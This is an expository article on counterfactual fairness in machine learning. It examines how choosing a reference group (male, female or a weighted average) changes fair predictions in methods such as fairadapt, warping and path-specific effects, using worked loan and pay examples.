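# The choice of reference group in counterfactual fairness: how it changes the fair prediction, and whether any choice is privileged

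## What counterfactual fairness requires and what it leaves open

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for predictions about people, such as credit scores, insurance risks or forecasts of exam results. A prediction meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person's sex, race or other protected attribute been different. A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic whose effect on a decision someone wants to remove. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard, and machine learning researchers have since built many methods for meeting it.

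Many of those methods involve choosing a reference value, which is the value of the protected attribute whose treatment everyone receives. Suppose a lender's scores are lower for women than for men who are alike in every respect that ought to count. The lender can give everyone the score a man would get (reference value "male"), the score a woman would get (reference value "female"), or something in between. Sex makes no difference to anyone's score under any of these schemes, but the scores differ between schemes, and so may the list of people who get a loan. Whether there is a good reason to prefer one reference value depends first on how much the standard itself specifies.

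Deleting A from the inputs does not meet the standard, because other inputs carry its effects. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a preference for red cars. People of a certain race also buy red cars more often, though they drive no more aggressively. An insurer that ignores race but charges more for red cars will overcharge that group. In a linear version, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU. The fair prediction, γU, equals (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, so the insurer has to know A to subtract its effect.

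### Causal models and the latent rank

Working out what a person's score would have been requires a model of how the score came about. A causal graph draws each variable as a point, with arrows from causes to their direct effects. A structural causal model adds equations that make each variable a function of its direct causes and a background term, usually written U. This term stands for everything else that influences the variable, and nothing in the model affects it.

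Changing a variable in such a model means overriding its equation and leaving the others alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. To find out what a low flame would have done, we replace the flame's equation with the value "low" and solve the other equations again. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same because changing a variable changes only its effects, not its causes.

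Suppose 70% of a bank's loan applicants are men and 30% are women. Men score 40 + 40u and women score 30 + 40u, where u is spread evenly from 0 to 1 within each sex. The bank approves anyone who scores 60 or more. A man reaches 60 when u is at least 0.5 and a woman when u is at least 0.75, so the bank approves half of the men and a quarter of the women. Overall, it approves 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5% of applicants.

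The number u is the applicant's latent rank, from 0 to 1, among people with the same values of the variable's causes. Sex is the only cause here, so u is the applicant's rank within their own sex. The usual assumption is that a person's rank would stay the same if their sex were different. For example, a woman who does better than 60% of women would, as a man, have done better than 60% of men (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019, *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*).

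Given the model, computing a counterfactual takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One example is a woman who scores 58.

1. Abduction: infer the background term from what is known about her. Since 30 + 40u = 58, her rank is u = 0.7.
2. Action: change A from female to male, and nothing else.
3. Prediction: recompute what depends on A. Her score as a man is 40 + 40 × 0.7 = 68.

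The bank rejects her at 58 and would have approved her at 68.

The figure of 68 depends on an assumption about ranks. Plečko and Meinshausen concede that no data can verify it, because nobody ever observes the same person as a woman and as a man. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, makes a related point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. A statistician can always compute a rank between 0 and 1 from a continuous score, but treating that rank as a trait the person would have kept requires a further, causal assumption.

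In some cases the assumption looks wrong. Silva discusses one that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic raised, about law school applicants with a disability that halves the hours they can study. Anyone who still manages to apply is probably exceptional, so an average rank among the disabled applicants should correspond to a high rank among the others. Carrying the rank over unchanged makes such a candidate look average. Silva replies that a fair predictor can still put the disabled candidate ahead of a non-disabled one with the same raw score. In the bank example, a woman and a man who both score 60 have ranks of 0.75 and 0.5, so any fair score that rises with u places her above him. This answers the complaint that the method makes no correction for hardship, but it doesn't show that the correction is large enough. For the imaginary bank, the assumption holds by stipulation, with ranks carrying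 over exactly and u independent of sex.

### The definition

Write X for the recorded features other than A, and Ŷ for the prediction. Let E be the evidence about one person, namely that their features X are x and their attribute A is a. Kusner and colleagues call Ŷ counterfactually fair if, whatever that evidence is,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid E) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid E)$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The subscript a′ means "with A set to a′". Both sides describe the same actual person, with features x and attribute a, and both use what those facts reveal about the person's background term. The left side gives the chances of each prediction in the actual world, and the right side gives them in the world where the attribute was a′. The two must agree.

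Critics have asked whether "the same person with a different race" means anything. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that applying the definition requires first choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what counts as close to the actual one. Kusner and colleagues treat "changing race" as shorthand for a set of narrower changes, some of which experimenters actually make, such as randomising the names on job applications. This reply is reasonable when a lender reacts to a name, but weaker for effects that build up over a lifetime.

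If the counterfactuals make sense, counterfactual fairness at the bank requires only that a predictor give each person and that person's counterpart the same value. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient when U is independent of A and a person's features and attribute together determine U, both of which hold at the bank. The woman at 58 and the man at 68 are counterparts because both have rank 0.7, so they must receive the same prediction. That prediction could be 68, 58 or 12, and the definition doesn't make either counterpart the standard for the other.

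Audits built on the definition have the same symmetry. Zhou and colleagues measure unfairness by the average absolute gap between a person's prediction and their counterpart's, which is 10 points for the bank's current scores. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes an audit that instead counts how many decisions flip when A changes. At the bank, a third of the rejected women would be approved as men, and half of the approved men would be rejected as women. All of these measures fall to zero if the bank scores everyone as men or if it scores everyone as women.

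### Why the definition does not fix the level

Any prediction g(U) is counterfactually fair, whatever the function g. Setting A to a new value overrides the equation for A and recomputes the variables that depend on it. U does not depend on A, so U and g(U) keep their values. Both sides of the definition are therefore the distribution of g(U) given X = x and A = a.

In the bank example, the converse also holds, so the fair predictors are exactly the functions of the latent rank u. A person's score and sex together determine u, so any prediction based on them is a function of u and A. Fairness requires that function to take the same value for both sexes at each u, so it can depend only on u. A lender could also add random noise, provided the noise did not depend on sex.

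That family is very large. It includes a constant prediction of 50 for every applicant, and 80 − 40u, which ranks the best applicants last. Silva remarks that even coin-flip predictions would be counterfactually fair, though poor. If g(u) belongs to the family, so does g(u) plus any constant, so the definition cannot determine the general level of the predictions.

If u is independent of sex, so that men and women hold each rank equally often, then g(u) has the same distribution in both groups, a condition known as demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) prove this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They also argue that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, which Silva rejects because equal distributions across groups do not guarantee equal treatment of each person and their counterpart. Whoever is right, parity does not determine the level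 of the prediction, because any distribution satisfies it as long as both groups share it.

Most of the functions in the family are silly, and nobody would propose them. The trouble is that several sensible ones remain. Let A be 0 for men and 1 for women, so that the bank's scores become

40 + 40u − 10A.

To take sex out of this formula while keeping its shape, replace A with a fixed number c, the same for everyone. The result, 40 + 40u − 10c, is a function of u and therefore fair. Each value of c gives a different fair target, meaning the score assigned to a person in some hypothetical world where sex has no unwanted effect. Three choices have an obvious interpretation:

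| Reference | c | Fair target | Score at u = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0 | 40 + 40u | 68 |
| Female | 1 | 30 + 40u | 58 |
| Group-weighted average | 0.3 | 37 + 40u | 65 |

The group-weighted average weights the two sexes' scores by their shares of the applicants, which gives 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 37. The three targets differ only by a constant, so they rank the applicants identically. With the cut-off at 60, however, an applicant of rank 0.7 gets the loan under the first and third targets but not under the second. The definition also allows values of c outside the range from 0 to 1. Setting c = −2 gives 60 + 40u, under which the bank approves every applicant.

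The insurer in the red-car example did not face this decision, because the accident rate was γU for every race. Once the insurer had removed the effect of race from the car's colour, the true accident rate was the obvious thing to predict. The difficulty arises when the attribute affects the outcome being predicted. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, social discrimination affects students' success after university, so Y = γU + ηA. A fair prediction of Y must replace A with some number, and the data contain at least two candidates.

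Their supplement shows, perhaps unintentionally, how far apart the candidates can be. They fitted a causal model to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, with race and one latent trait as causes of what happened during the stop. The police made 5,659 arrests. Under the model, they would have made 3,722 if every man had been White and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. They present the model as an illustration without a solid theoretical basis, so the counts are weak evidence about New York. But the same model produced both hypothetical totals, and in each scenario all the men have the same race, so race cannot account for any difference between them.

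So the level of the fair predictions has to come from something other than the definition. Kusner and colleagues note in the original paper that their definition is "agnostic with respect to how good a predictor" is, and their algorithm sets the level in a separate step, by choosing the predictor g that best fits the recorded outcomes. They tried this on survey data from 21,790 law students. They inferred each student's latent "knowledge" from grades and admission test scores, then used it to predict first-year grades. The level of the fair predictions therefore came from recorded grades, which they believed were biased by race and sex. Silva also treats the constraint that counterfactual fairness places on the predictor as separate from the loss function, the measure of error that the modeller minimises.

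If the modeller minimises squared error, the bank's fair prediction is 37 + 40u, because the weighted mean at each rank is the number closest to the scores of both sexes. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, and Zhou and colleagues prove general versions of this result. Plečko and Meinshausen instead set A to a baseline value, male in their example, which gives 40 + 40u. Silva illustrates a fair predictor with a weighted sum of the scores a person would get with and without the attribute, where the modeller can choose any positive weights. *What Is Fairness?* (2022) treats counterfactual fairness as only a necessary condition. It proposes training, testing and predicting inside one fictitious fair world, which at least makes the choice of world explicit.

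### A different problem from not knowing the causal model

Researchers have written more about another source of disagreement, uncertainty about which causal model is true. Russell, Kusner and colleagues observed in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) that different causal models generally yield different fair predictors, and that in the limit only constant predictions are fair under every possible model. They proposed requiring only approximate fairness across several plausible models at once.

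The equations of the imaginary bank's model are known, and every applicant's rank follows exactly from score and sex. There are still three reasonable fair targets, and neither more data nor an experiment would reduce that number.

Both problems can occur in the same case. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two loan officers who hold different causal models and reach different verdicts on fairness, which is the problem Russell and colleagues had in mind. The paper also computes, within a single officer's model, what share of applicants would gain approval if everyone were female and what share if everyone were male. For one officer, with the approval threshold at 0.70, the all-female rate is 45 percentage points below the all-male rate. Proving that officer's model correct would settle the disagreement between the officers, but the bank would still have to choose which of the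 two rates to adopt.

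## Mapping everyone to one group's distribution

A bank that has chosen a causal model can remove the effect of sex by pre-processing, which means changing its records before it fits an ordinary predictive model to them. It replaces each woman's values with those in the men's distribution that match her rank among women, or does the reverse for men. Two pre-processing methods, fairadapt and rank-preserving interventional distributions, make the choice of reference value explicit.

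### fairadapt

Plečko and Meinshausen developed fairadapt and released it as an R package. It rests on what they call the quantile preservation assumption, which extends the idea of a fixed rank to a chain of variables. Each variable that A affects has its own latent rank, which compares a person with others who have the same values of that variable's direct causes. They assume that none of these ranks would change if A did. In the published 2020 version of their paper, they find this most appealing where the rank reflects individual effort that the recorded variables do not explain. They also assume that the ranks are independent of each other and that nothing in the model causes A.

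To see the method at work, give the bank a slightly richer model, in which sex affects both income (in thousands of dollars) and the score:

$$\text{income} = 30 + 20u_1 - 5A$$

$$\text{score} = 10 + \text{income} + 20u_2 - 5A$$

A woman still scores 10 points less than a man with the same ranks, but 5 of those points now come through her income. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Set A to its baseline value, 0, for everyone.
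2. Put the variables that A affects in causal order, here income and then score.
3. For the next variable in the order, estimate how its value depends on its direct causes and on rank, and read off each person's rank.
4. Recompute the variable from the same rank and the new values of its causes, then return to step 3.

Step 1 introduces the reference value. The words "men" and "women" don't appear in any later step, but A is one of the causes in step 4, so every recomputed value is a value for the baseline group.

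A woman who earns 39 and scores 58 has an income rank of u₁ = 0.7 among women, because 25 + 20 × 0.7 = 39. A man at that rank earns 44, so her income becomes 44. Her score puts her at u₂ = 0.7 among women who earn 39. A man at that rank who earns 44 scores 10 + 44 + 14 = 68, so her score becomes 68. She has to be compared with men who earn 44, because comparing her with men who earn 39 would give her a score of 63 and leave in place the 5 points she loses through income. If step 1 sets A to 1 instead, her values stay the same, and a man who earns 44 and scores 68 is mapped to 39 and 58.

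The equations are unknown for real data, so fairadapt estimates them. By default it uses quantile regression forests, which combine many decision trees to estimate a whole distribution and not only its average. In *fairadapt*, Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2021) demonstrated the package on artificial university admissions data. With a training sample of only 200 students, it removed most but not all of the effect of sex, reducing the gap between the sexes in average final score from 0.68 to 0.11.

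The method depends little on which group is the baseline, as the two versions of the paper show. In the 2019 preprint, the main example concerned loans and the baseline was male, so women's education and salaries changed. In the published version, Plečko and Meinshausen used university admission as the example and made the baseline female, so men's grades and test scores changed. The algorithm begins by setting A to 0 in both versions, but 0 means male in the preprint and female in the published version.

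Plečko and Meinshausen call their choice of baseline "somewhat arbitrary" in the preprint, under the heading "Is there really a baseline?" They give the example of predicting whether people on parole will reoffend, where a White baseline makes the predictions more optimistic for everyone than a Black baseline would. When they applied fairadapt to records of American defendants, using White people as the baseline, it reduced one 30-year-old man's count of prior offences from 20 to 11.

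#### Why the labels matter

The transformation covers the outcomes in the training data (the labels) as well as the features, and transforming the labels affects the level of the predictions. Suppose the bank predicts scores from income alone, and transforms the incomes but not the scores. A transformed income determines u₁ but gives no information about sex, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average recorded score of all men and women at that rank, which is 47 + 20u₁. This prediction is the same whether the bank uses men's or women's incomes as the baseline. If the bank transforms the scores too, the prediction becomes 50 + 20u₁ under the male baseline and 40 + 20u₁ under the female one.

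Plečko and Meinshausen had another reason for adapting the labels, which applies when the modeller leaves part of the attribute's effect in place. They also describe the alternative of training on the recorded data and then applying the model to transformed records. If the model is accurate, both methods give the same average prediction, which is the average outcome in a population where everyone has A = 0.

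#### Distorting the data as little as possible

Plečko and Meinshausen want to change the data no more than necessary, but this aim doesn't determine which group should be the baseline. They minimise the change subject to the condition that everyone ends up with the baseline group's distribution, so the baseline has to be chosen first. If men are the baseline, matching women to men of equal rank moves people the smallest average distance of all the ways to turn the women's distribution into the men's.

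If the bank used the same aim to pick the target, the choice would depend on the sizes of the groups. Raising the women's scores by 10 points affects 30% of applicants, for an average change of 3 points, while lowering the men's by 10 points affects 70%, for an average change of 7. The rule therefore favours the larger group as the reference, regardless of how that group got its scores. But a group's smaller size seems a poor reason to reject the way it is treated as the standard.

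#### Who faces the lottery

The choice of baseline also matters when a variable has only a few possible values. Suppose half of the baseline group has a good credit record and 40% of the other group does. People in the other group without a good record all look the same in the data, so they can't be ranked to determine which of them would have had one. fairadapt gives a good record to a random one in six of them, which raises the group's share from 40% to 50%. With the baseline reversed, the same procedure would take away the good record of one in five people who have one in the better-off group.

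Only people outside the baseline group enter this lottery. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that people might accept it as positive discrimination when the baseline is the advantaged group, since the disadvantaged can then only gain. The lottery would be much harder to defend if the baseline were the disadvantaged group, because the advantaged could then only be made worse off, even though it would remove the effect of the attribute just as well.

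### A world where sex has no effect

*Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) proposes a similar mapping with a different goal, taken from *What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl). That paper starts from Aristotle's principle that equals deserve equal treatment and unequals unequal treatment. Two loan applicants might count as equal if they are equally likely to repay. If sex affects that likelihood and society decides the difference should not count, the lender needs to compare applicants on some other likelihood.

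Bothmann, Peters and Bischl take the distribution from a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. A woman in this world is still a woman, but her sex doesn't affect her finances. Kusner and colleagues instead use a counterfactual world in which she becomes a man and men still have a financial advantage.

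#### The rule

Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker illustrate the method with a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. In their causal graph, sex and age affect how much credit a person asks for and whether their savings are small, and all four affect whether the person is a good credit risk. They chose the graph for illustration and do not claim evidence for it.

To build the fictitious world, they replace each value that sex affects. Let X be the credit amount, C age and G sex. For a person with amount x, age c and sex g, the new amount x̃ satisfies

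$$\Pr(X \le \tilde{x} \mid C=c,\, G=m) = \Pr(X \le x \mid C=c,\, G=g)$$

The right side is the person's rank among people of the same age and sex. The left side converts that rank into the credit amount at the same rank among men of the same age. The reference value is G = m, where m stands for male. The same rule applies to savings and credit risk, so G = m appears three times. For credit risk, the rule compares the person with men who have the person's new credit amount and new savings, just as fairadapt compares scores at the new income.

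Estimating the full distribution of credit amounts at every age would take far more data than 1,000 records. Bothmann and colleagues therefore use a five-step shortcut, which they call warping. A 22-year-old woman in the data asked for 1,567, and the method changed this to 2,095. In the table below, those two figures are real, and the ones in between are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Calculation | Example |
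|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict the amount from age, with one model for women and one for men | 2,000 for a woman of 22; 2,600 for a man of 22 |
| 2 | Subtract the prediction for the person's own sex from the recorded amount | 1,567 − 2,000 = −433 |
| 3 | Rank the woman's residual among all the women's residuals | 0.40 |
| 4 | Find the men's residual at the same rank | −505 |
| 5 | Add it to the men's prediction at her age | 2,600 − 505 = 2,095 |

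Steps 4 and 5 use the reference value, since they take the residual and the prediction from men. The shortcut departs from the exact rule in step 3, which ranks the woman against women of all ages. That ranking is accurate only if residuals are distributed the same way at every age.

#### What happens to the predictions

The method also changed this woman's savings from small to not small. Her predicted probability of being a good risk rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Men's records stay the same because men are the reference group, but some men's predictions still change because the final model is trained on the women's new records as well as the men's original ones. One 57-year-old man's prediction fell from 0.91 to 0.87. On average, men's predictions did not change significantly.

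For continuous variables, the exact rule and fairadapt give the same new values if they use the same graph and the same reference. They differ in estimation. For yes-or-no variables, for example, warping carries fractional scores from one step to the next instead of drawing values at random.

Bothmann and colleagues compared the two methods in 1,000 simulations in which they knew the true fictitious world. The average gap between men's and women's predictions was 11.2 percentage points in the original data, and both methods cut it to about 0.2 points or less. Warping was better at identifying the people whom discrimination had hurt most. Its ranking of individuals had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true one, against 0.81 for fairadapt. The comparison probably overstates warping's advantage, because its models had the same mathematical form as the equations that generated the data,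 while fairadapt ran with its default forests.

### The objection to changing someone's sex or race

The warping rule gives a woman new values for credit amount, savings and credit risk but leaves her sex unchanged. Bothmann and colleagues designed it this way in response to a philosophical objection, for which they cite the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann.

The objection is that an instruction such as "set race to White", which is the kind fairadapt starts with, treats race as a separate component of a person that can change while everything else about them stays fixed. If race is instead a social position, made up largely of how other people classify and treat someone, there may be no such component. Changing a person's race while keeping their history of treatment would not really change their race, and without that history there is little left to change.

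To warp the record, the lender only has to replace 1,567 with 2,095. This operation is clear, and nobody has to say what this woman would have been like as a man. The new figure comes from the men's records, but using it is a decision about how to treat her.

This deals with part of the objection, because the method avoids claims about individual people in other worlds. But it still relies on causal claims about groups in the actual world. The causal graph has arrows from sex to credit amount and savings, and the definition of the fictitious world refers to the causal effects of sex. Someone who doubts that sex or race can be a cause in this sense will want to know what the arrows mean.

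This approach still needs a reference value because once the lender removes the arrow from sex to credit amount, something else has to determine the amount. The lender can convert the woman's rank of 0.40 into an amount only by choosing a distribution to read it from. The men's distribution gives 2,095, and the women's gives back 1,567.

### Are all references equally valid?

Bothmann and colleagues write that the reference group in their rule could be men, women or "something in between". They call these choices "equally valid from the perspective of removing the gender effect", and conclude that they are also equally valid from the perspective of fairness. The claim about removing the gender effect is correct and has a short proof.

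Let U be a latent rank that is independent of A. Replace the original variable with q(U), where q is any function that turns ranks into values, such as the men's quantile function. For any set B of possible values,

$$\Pr(q(U)\in B \mid A=a) = \Pr(U\in q^{-1}(B) \mid A=a) = \Pr(U\in q^{-1}(B))$$

Here q⁻¹(B) is the set of ranks that q maps into B. The first equality describes the same event in terms of ranks, and the second holds because U is independent of A. The result does not depend on a, so the new variable has the same distribution in every group, whatever q is.

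The argument extends to a chain of variables. If new income is a function of u₁, and the new score is a function of new income and u₂, then both are functions of the ranks alone. If the ranks are jointly independent of A, the whole new record is too, and so is any prediction from it. Other causes such as age can enter the functions if they and the ranks are jointly independent of A. The bank could even read incomes off the men's distribution and scores off the women's. Sex would still have no effect, although the resulting records would resemble those of neither group.

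#### When the premise fails

The proof holds only if U and A are independent and the modeller has found every variable that A affects. Bothmann and colleagues tested what happens when the modeller misses an effect. They simulated data in which sex also affected age at application, but ran the methods on a graph without that arrow. Warping reduced the average gap in predictions from 17.2 percentage points to 3.6, and fairadapt reduced it to 5.6. Changing the reference group would not fix this problem, because age would still carry information about sex into the predictions.

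#### What the proof leaves out

The proof uses only the fact that q does not depend on A. This is true of the male and female references, but also of constant scores and the other unreasonable members of the family of fair predictors.

The proof concerns only whether sex has an effect, so two fair worlds can both pass it and still differ in ways that people care about. A lender that uses men as the reference treats the 22-year-old as having a 79% chance of being a good risk. If her actual chance is nearer the original estimate of 58%, because the causes of the difference still affect her, the lender will lose money on loans to people like her. Using women as the reference would avoid raising her estimate, but it would lower the estimates for men, some of whom would lose loans they would have repaid. Bothmann and colleagues also ran their simulations with the direction reversed and report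 that the main difference was a level shift in everyone's predictions.

Removing the effect is therefore enough for fairness only if nothing else about the fictitious world matters for fairness. The framework in *What Is Fairness?* does not clearly include this assumption. In that framework, a treatment is fair if it follows from applying a rule society has chosen, such as "approve anyone who scores 60 or more", to a person's merit in the fictitious world. At the bank, that rule approves an applicant of rank 0.7 when men are the reference group and rejects the same applicant when women are, and each decision is fair by the standard of its own fictitious world.

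Bothmann, Peters and Bischl list three value judgements that people must make before modelling starts: which attributes to protect, what makes people equal for the task, and how treatment should depend on that. The second judgement is incomplete without a choice of reference group, which they do not list. The definition of the fictitious world ensures that a woman and a man who differ only in sex have the same merit, but it does not determine how much.

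A defender of equal validity could reply that adjusting the cut-off can offset the choice of reference. If the bank approves applicants at 60 under the male reference and at 50 under the female one, it approves the same people. This works for the bank because the two distributions differ by a constant. But people who disagreed about the reference will now disagree about the cut-off. Adjusting the cut-off also doesn't help when the prediction itself matters, as when a lender uses predicted risk to set an interest rate.

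### Group fairness measures cannot choose either

One could compare the references using statistical measures of fairness, such as demographic parity. Other measures compare how often the model wrongly gives people in each group a positive prediction (the false positive rate) or a negative one (the false negative rate). Predictive parity requires that positive predictions be right equally often in each group. An impossibility theorem shows that a model cannot satisfy predictive parity and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, unless the groups have the same base rate (the share of people whose true outcome is positive) or the predictions are perfect.

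*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) shows that the conflict disappears in the fictitious world. The features and the outcome there are jointly independent of A, so the prediction and the outcome are too. Any rate that compares predictions with outcomes is therefore the same in every group. The fictitious world is the theorem's exceptional case of equal base rates.

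They tested this on 83,808 home loan applications in Wisconsin in 2022, 94.8% from White applicants and 5.2% from Black applicants. The outcome was whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. They used the White applicants as the reference group and ran both fairadapt and warping. In the table, each fairness measure is 1 minus the gap between the groups, so 1 means no gap.

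| | Recorded data | fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.809 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| False positive rate | 0.840 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| False negative rate | 0.823 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Predictive parity | 0.891 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| Approval rate, Black applicants | 48.6% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Approval rate, White applicants | 67.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Pre-processing hardly reduced accuracy. The chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one was 0.716 in the recorded data, 0.712 after fairadapt and 0.713 after warping. Leininger and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy no longer conflict once the modeller measures both in the fictitious world. But the pre-processing itself generated the approvals they used to measure accuracy in that world. High accuracy shows that a model can predict those approvals, but is no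 evidence that a fair lender would have made them. Leininger and colleagues justify the equal base rates by supposing that the real gap is due entirely to past discrimination and biased data collection. That would explain why the rates should be equal, but not why both should be 67.9%.

Leininger and colleagues note that mapping the White applicants to the Black applicants' distribution would eliminate the effect of race just as well. By the argument from independence, all four fairness measures would again be close to 1. But the approval rate would be roughly 49% for both groups, and about 15,000 fewer of the 83,808 applications would be approved.

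## The reference value when only part of the effect is removed

When fairadapt or warping removes the whole effect of sex, men and women end up with the same distribution of scores, whichever sex is the reference. But people often object to only part of the effect. If the method removes only that part, some difference between the groups remains, and the choice of reference value can change its size.

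### Fair and unfair routes

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses the well-known case of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Among 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. Women applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and once the analysis accounts for department, sex has no further effect on the decision. Someone who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own business would not want to remove the effect of sex that passes through that choice.

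Chiappa and Gillam weaken counterfactual fairness by requiring only that a decision about a person would have been the same if the person's protected attribute A had been different along the unfair routes. A route is a chain of arrows in the causal graph from A to the outcome. The part of A's effect that travels along a chosen set of routes is a path-specific effect.

To remove only part of the effect, someone has to decide which routes are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, cite a US appeals court, which wrote in 1996 that discrimination cases depend on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different "and everything else had been the same". On this view, the direct route from sex to the decision is unfair, and routes through qualifications are fair. But they add that whether a route is fair depends on the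 job. For example, the route through a physical fitness test may be fair in hiring for construction but unfair in hiring for accounting.

Even when everyone agrees on the routes, the size of the unfair effect can depend on which group the comparison starts from.

### Two directions for the direct effect

Let M be a mediator, a variable such as experience that lies on an indirect route from A to the outcome Y. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome a person would have if A were a on the direct route, but M took the value it would have had if A were a′. Nabi and Shpitser compare this to a nicotine patch, which gives a person a smoker's exposure to nicotine but a non-smoker's exposure to smoke.

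The natural direct effect from a′ to a is the average change in the outcome when A changes on the direct route and the mediator stays where a′ would have put it:

$$\text{NDE}_{a'\to a} = E[Y(a, M(a'))] - E[Y(a', M(a'))]$$

The effect in the other direction swaps the two values:

$$\text{NDE}_{a\to a'} = E[Y(a', M(a))] - E[Y(a, M(a))]$$

The two formulas can give numbers that differ in size as well as sign, because the first holds the mediator at one group's values and the second holds it at the other's.

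Suppose an employer pays men $20,000 plus $3,000 for each year of experience, and women $20,000 plus $2,000 for each year. Men average 10 years of experience and women 6. Assume that only the direct effect of sex on pay is unfair, so the employer may still pay more for experience.

| | Men's average pay | Women's average pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Everyone at men's rates | 50 | 38 | 12 |
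| Everyone at women's rates | 40 | 32 | 8 |

The natural direct effect from female to male is 38 − 32 = 6, and from male to female it is 40 − 50 = −10. If we use the first effect, 6 of the gap of 18 counts as discrimination and 12 as legitimate. If we use the second, 10 counts as discrimination and 8 as legitimate. Under both corrected schemes, a man and a woman with equal experience earn the same, so neither scheme leaves a direct effect of sex.

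The two answers differ because sex and experience interact, so the penalty for being a woman grows with experience. Suppose instead that the employer paid men 20 plus 3 per year of experience and women 14 plus 3 per year. The averages would still be 50 and 32, but the direct effect would be 6 in one direction and −6 in the other, and a gap of 12 would remain at either group's rates. Switching the reference group would then only shift everyone's prediction by the same 6.

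In general, if

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 AM$$

plus random noise, with A = 0 for men and 1 for women, the direct effect from male to female is β₁ + β₃E[M(0)], and from female to male it is −(β₁ + β₃E[M(1)]). These have the same size and opposite signs if there is no interaction (β₃ = 0) or if the mediator has the same average in both groups. In the original pay example, β₁ is 0 and β₃ is −1, which gives −10 and 6.

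An interaction also weakens the defence that changing the cut-off can offset a change of reference. Suppose the employer adds a bonus for qualifications, on the same terms for both sexes, and ranks candidates by the pay they would merit. One candidate has 10 years of experience and no bonus, and the other has 6 years and a bonus of 10. They would merit 50 and 48 at men's rates, and 40 and 42 at women's rates. Switching from men's to women's rates therefore reverses their order, which no change of cut-off can undo.

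### Correcting people towards a baseline

Chiappa and Gillam set A to a baseline value along the unfair routes and leave it unchanged along the others. They apply this to the Adult data, a standard dataset of 48,842 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They treat the direct effect of sex on income as unfair, along with every effect that passes through marital status. They treat the effect of sex on education as fair, except for any part that passes through marital status. With men as the baseline, the method handles a woman's record as follows.

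1. Infer her background terms for marital status, education and employment from her record.
2. Recompute her marital status with A set to male.
3. Recompute her education and employment from the new marital status, with A left as female.
4. Predict her income from all the new values, with A set to male.

The same woman is therefore treated as male in two of the equations and as female in the others. In the pay example, where only the direct route is unfair, using men as the baseline means that a woman with 6 years of experience would keep her experience but be paid at men's rates, which would raise her pay from 32 to 38. With women as the baseline, she would stay at 32, and a man with 10 years of experience would fall from 50 to 40.

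When men are the baseline, their records need no correction, but Chiappa and Gillam also tried correcting them. They report accuracy at four stages of training, and at three of them it was 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher when they corrected only the women's records. Reconstructing a record from estimated background terms loses information. If the modeller skips the baseline group, as seems sensible, only the other group's records contain the resulting errors, much as only people outside the baseline group enter fairadapt's lottery.

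Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data to favour men and discriminate against women. They argued that because this bias affected both sexes, neither could serve as the baseline, so they averaged over the two sexes in proportion to their shares of the applicants. This gave an accuracy of 67.1%, close to the 67.9% they obtained from department alone.

This argument assumes that a baseline should be a group that is treated without bias. On that assumption, men are the right baseline for the Adult data only if employers pay men what they would pay everyone in the absence of discrimination, which is how economists describe the problem when they study wage gaps. The average over both sexes has a similar problem. It lies between two biased treatments, at a point determined by each sex's share of applicants, and those shares are not evidence of what an unbiased university would have done.

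#### Using each person's own group

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a definition that names no baseline group. Let Π be the set of unfair routes, D the decision, and W some of the person's recorded features. A policy is fair if, for every value a′,

$$E[D_{\Pi,A,a'} \mid W] = E[D \mid W]$$

The left side is the average decision if the attribute were a′ along the unfair paths and kept its actual value along the other paths. The baseline is therefore each person's own group.

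Their example is a college whose applicants' race affects their educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and their test scores. The college might accept the effect of opportunities on test scores through preparation but reject the direct effect, which may reflect access to coaching. To check its policy, it would recompute each applicant's test score with the opportunities of another race, keeping the applicant's own preparation, and see whether admission rates change.

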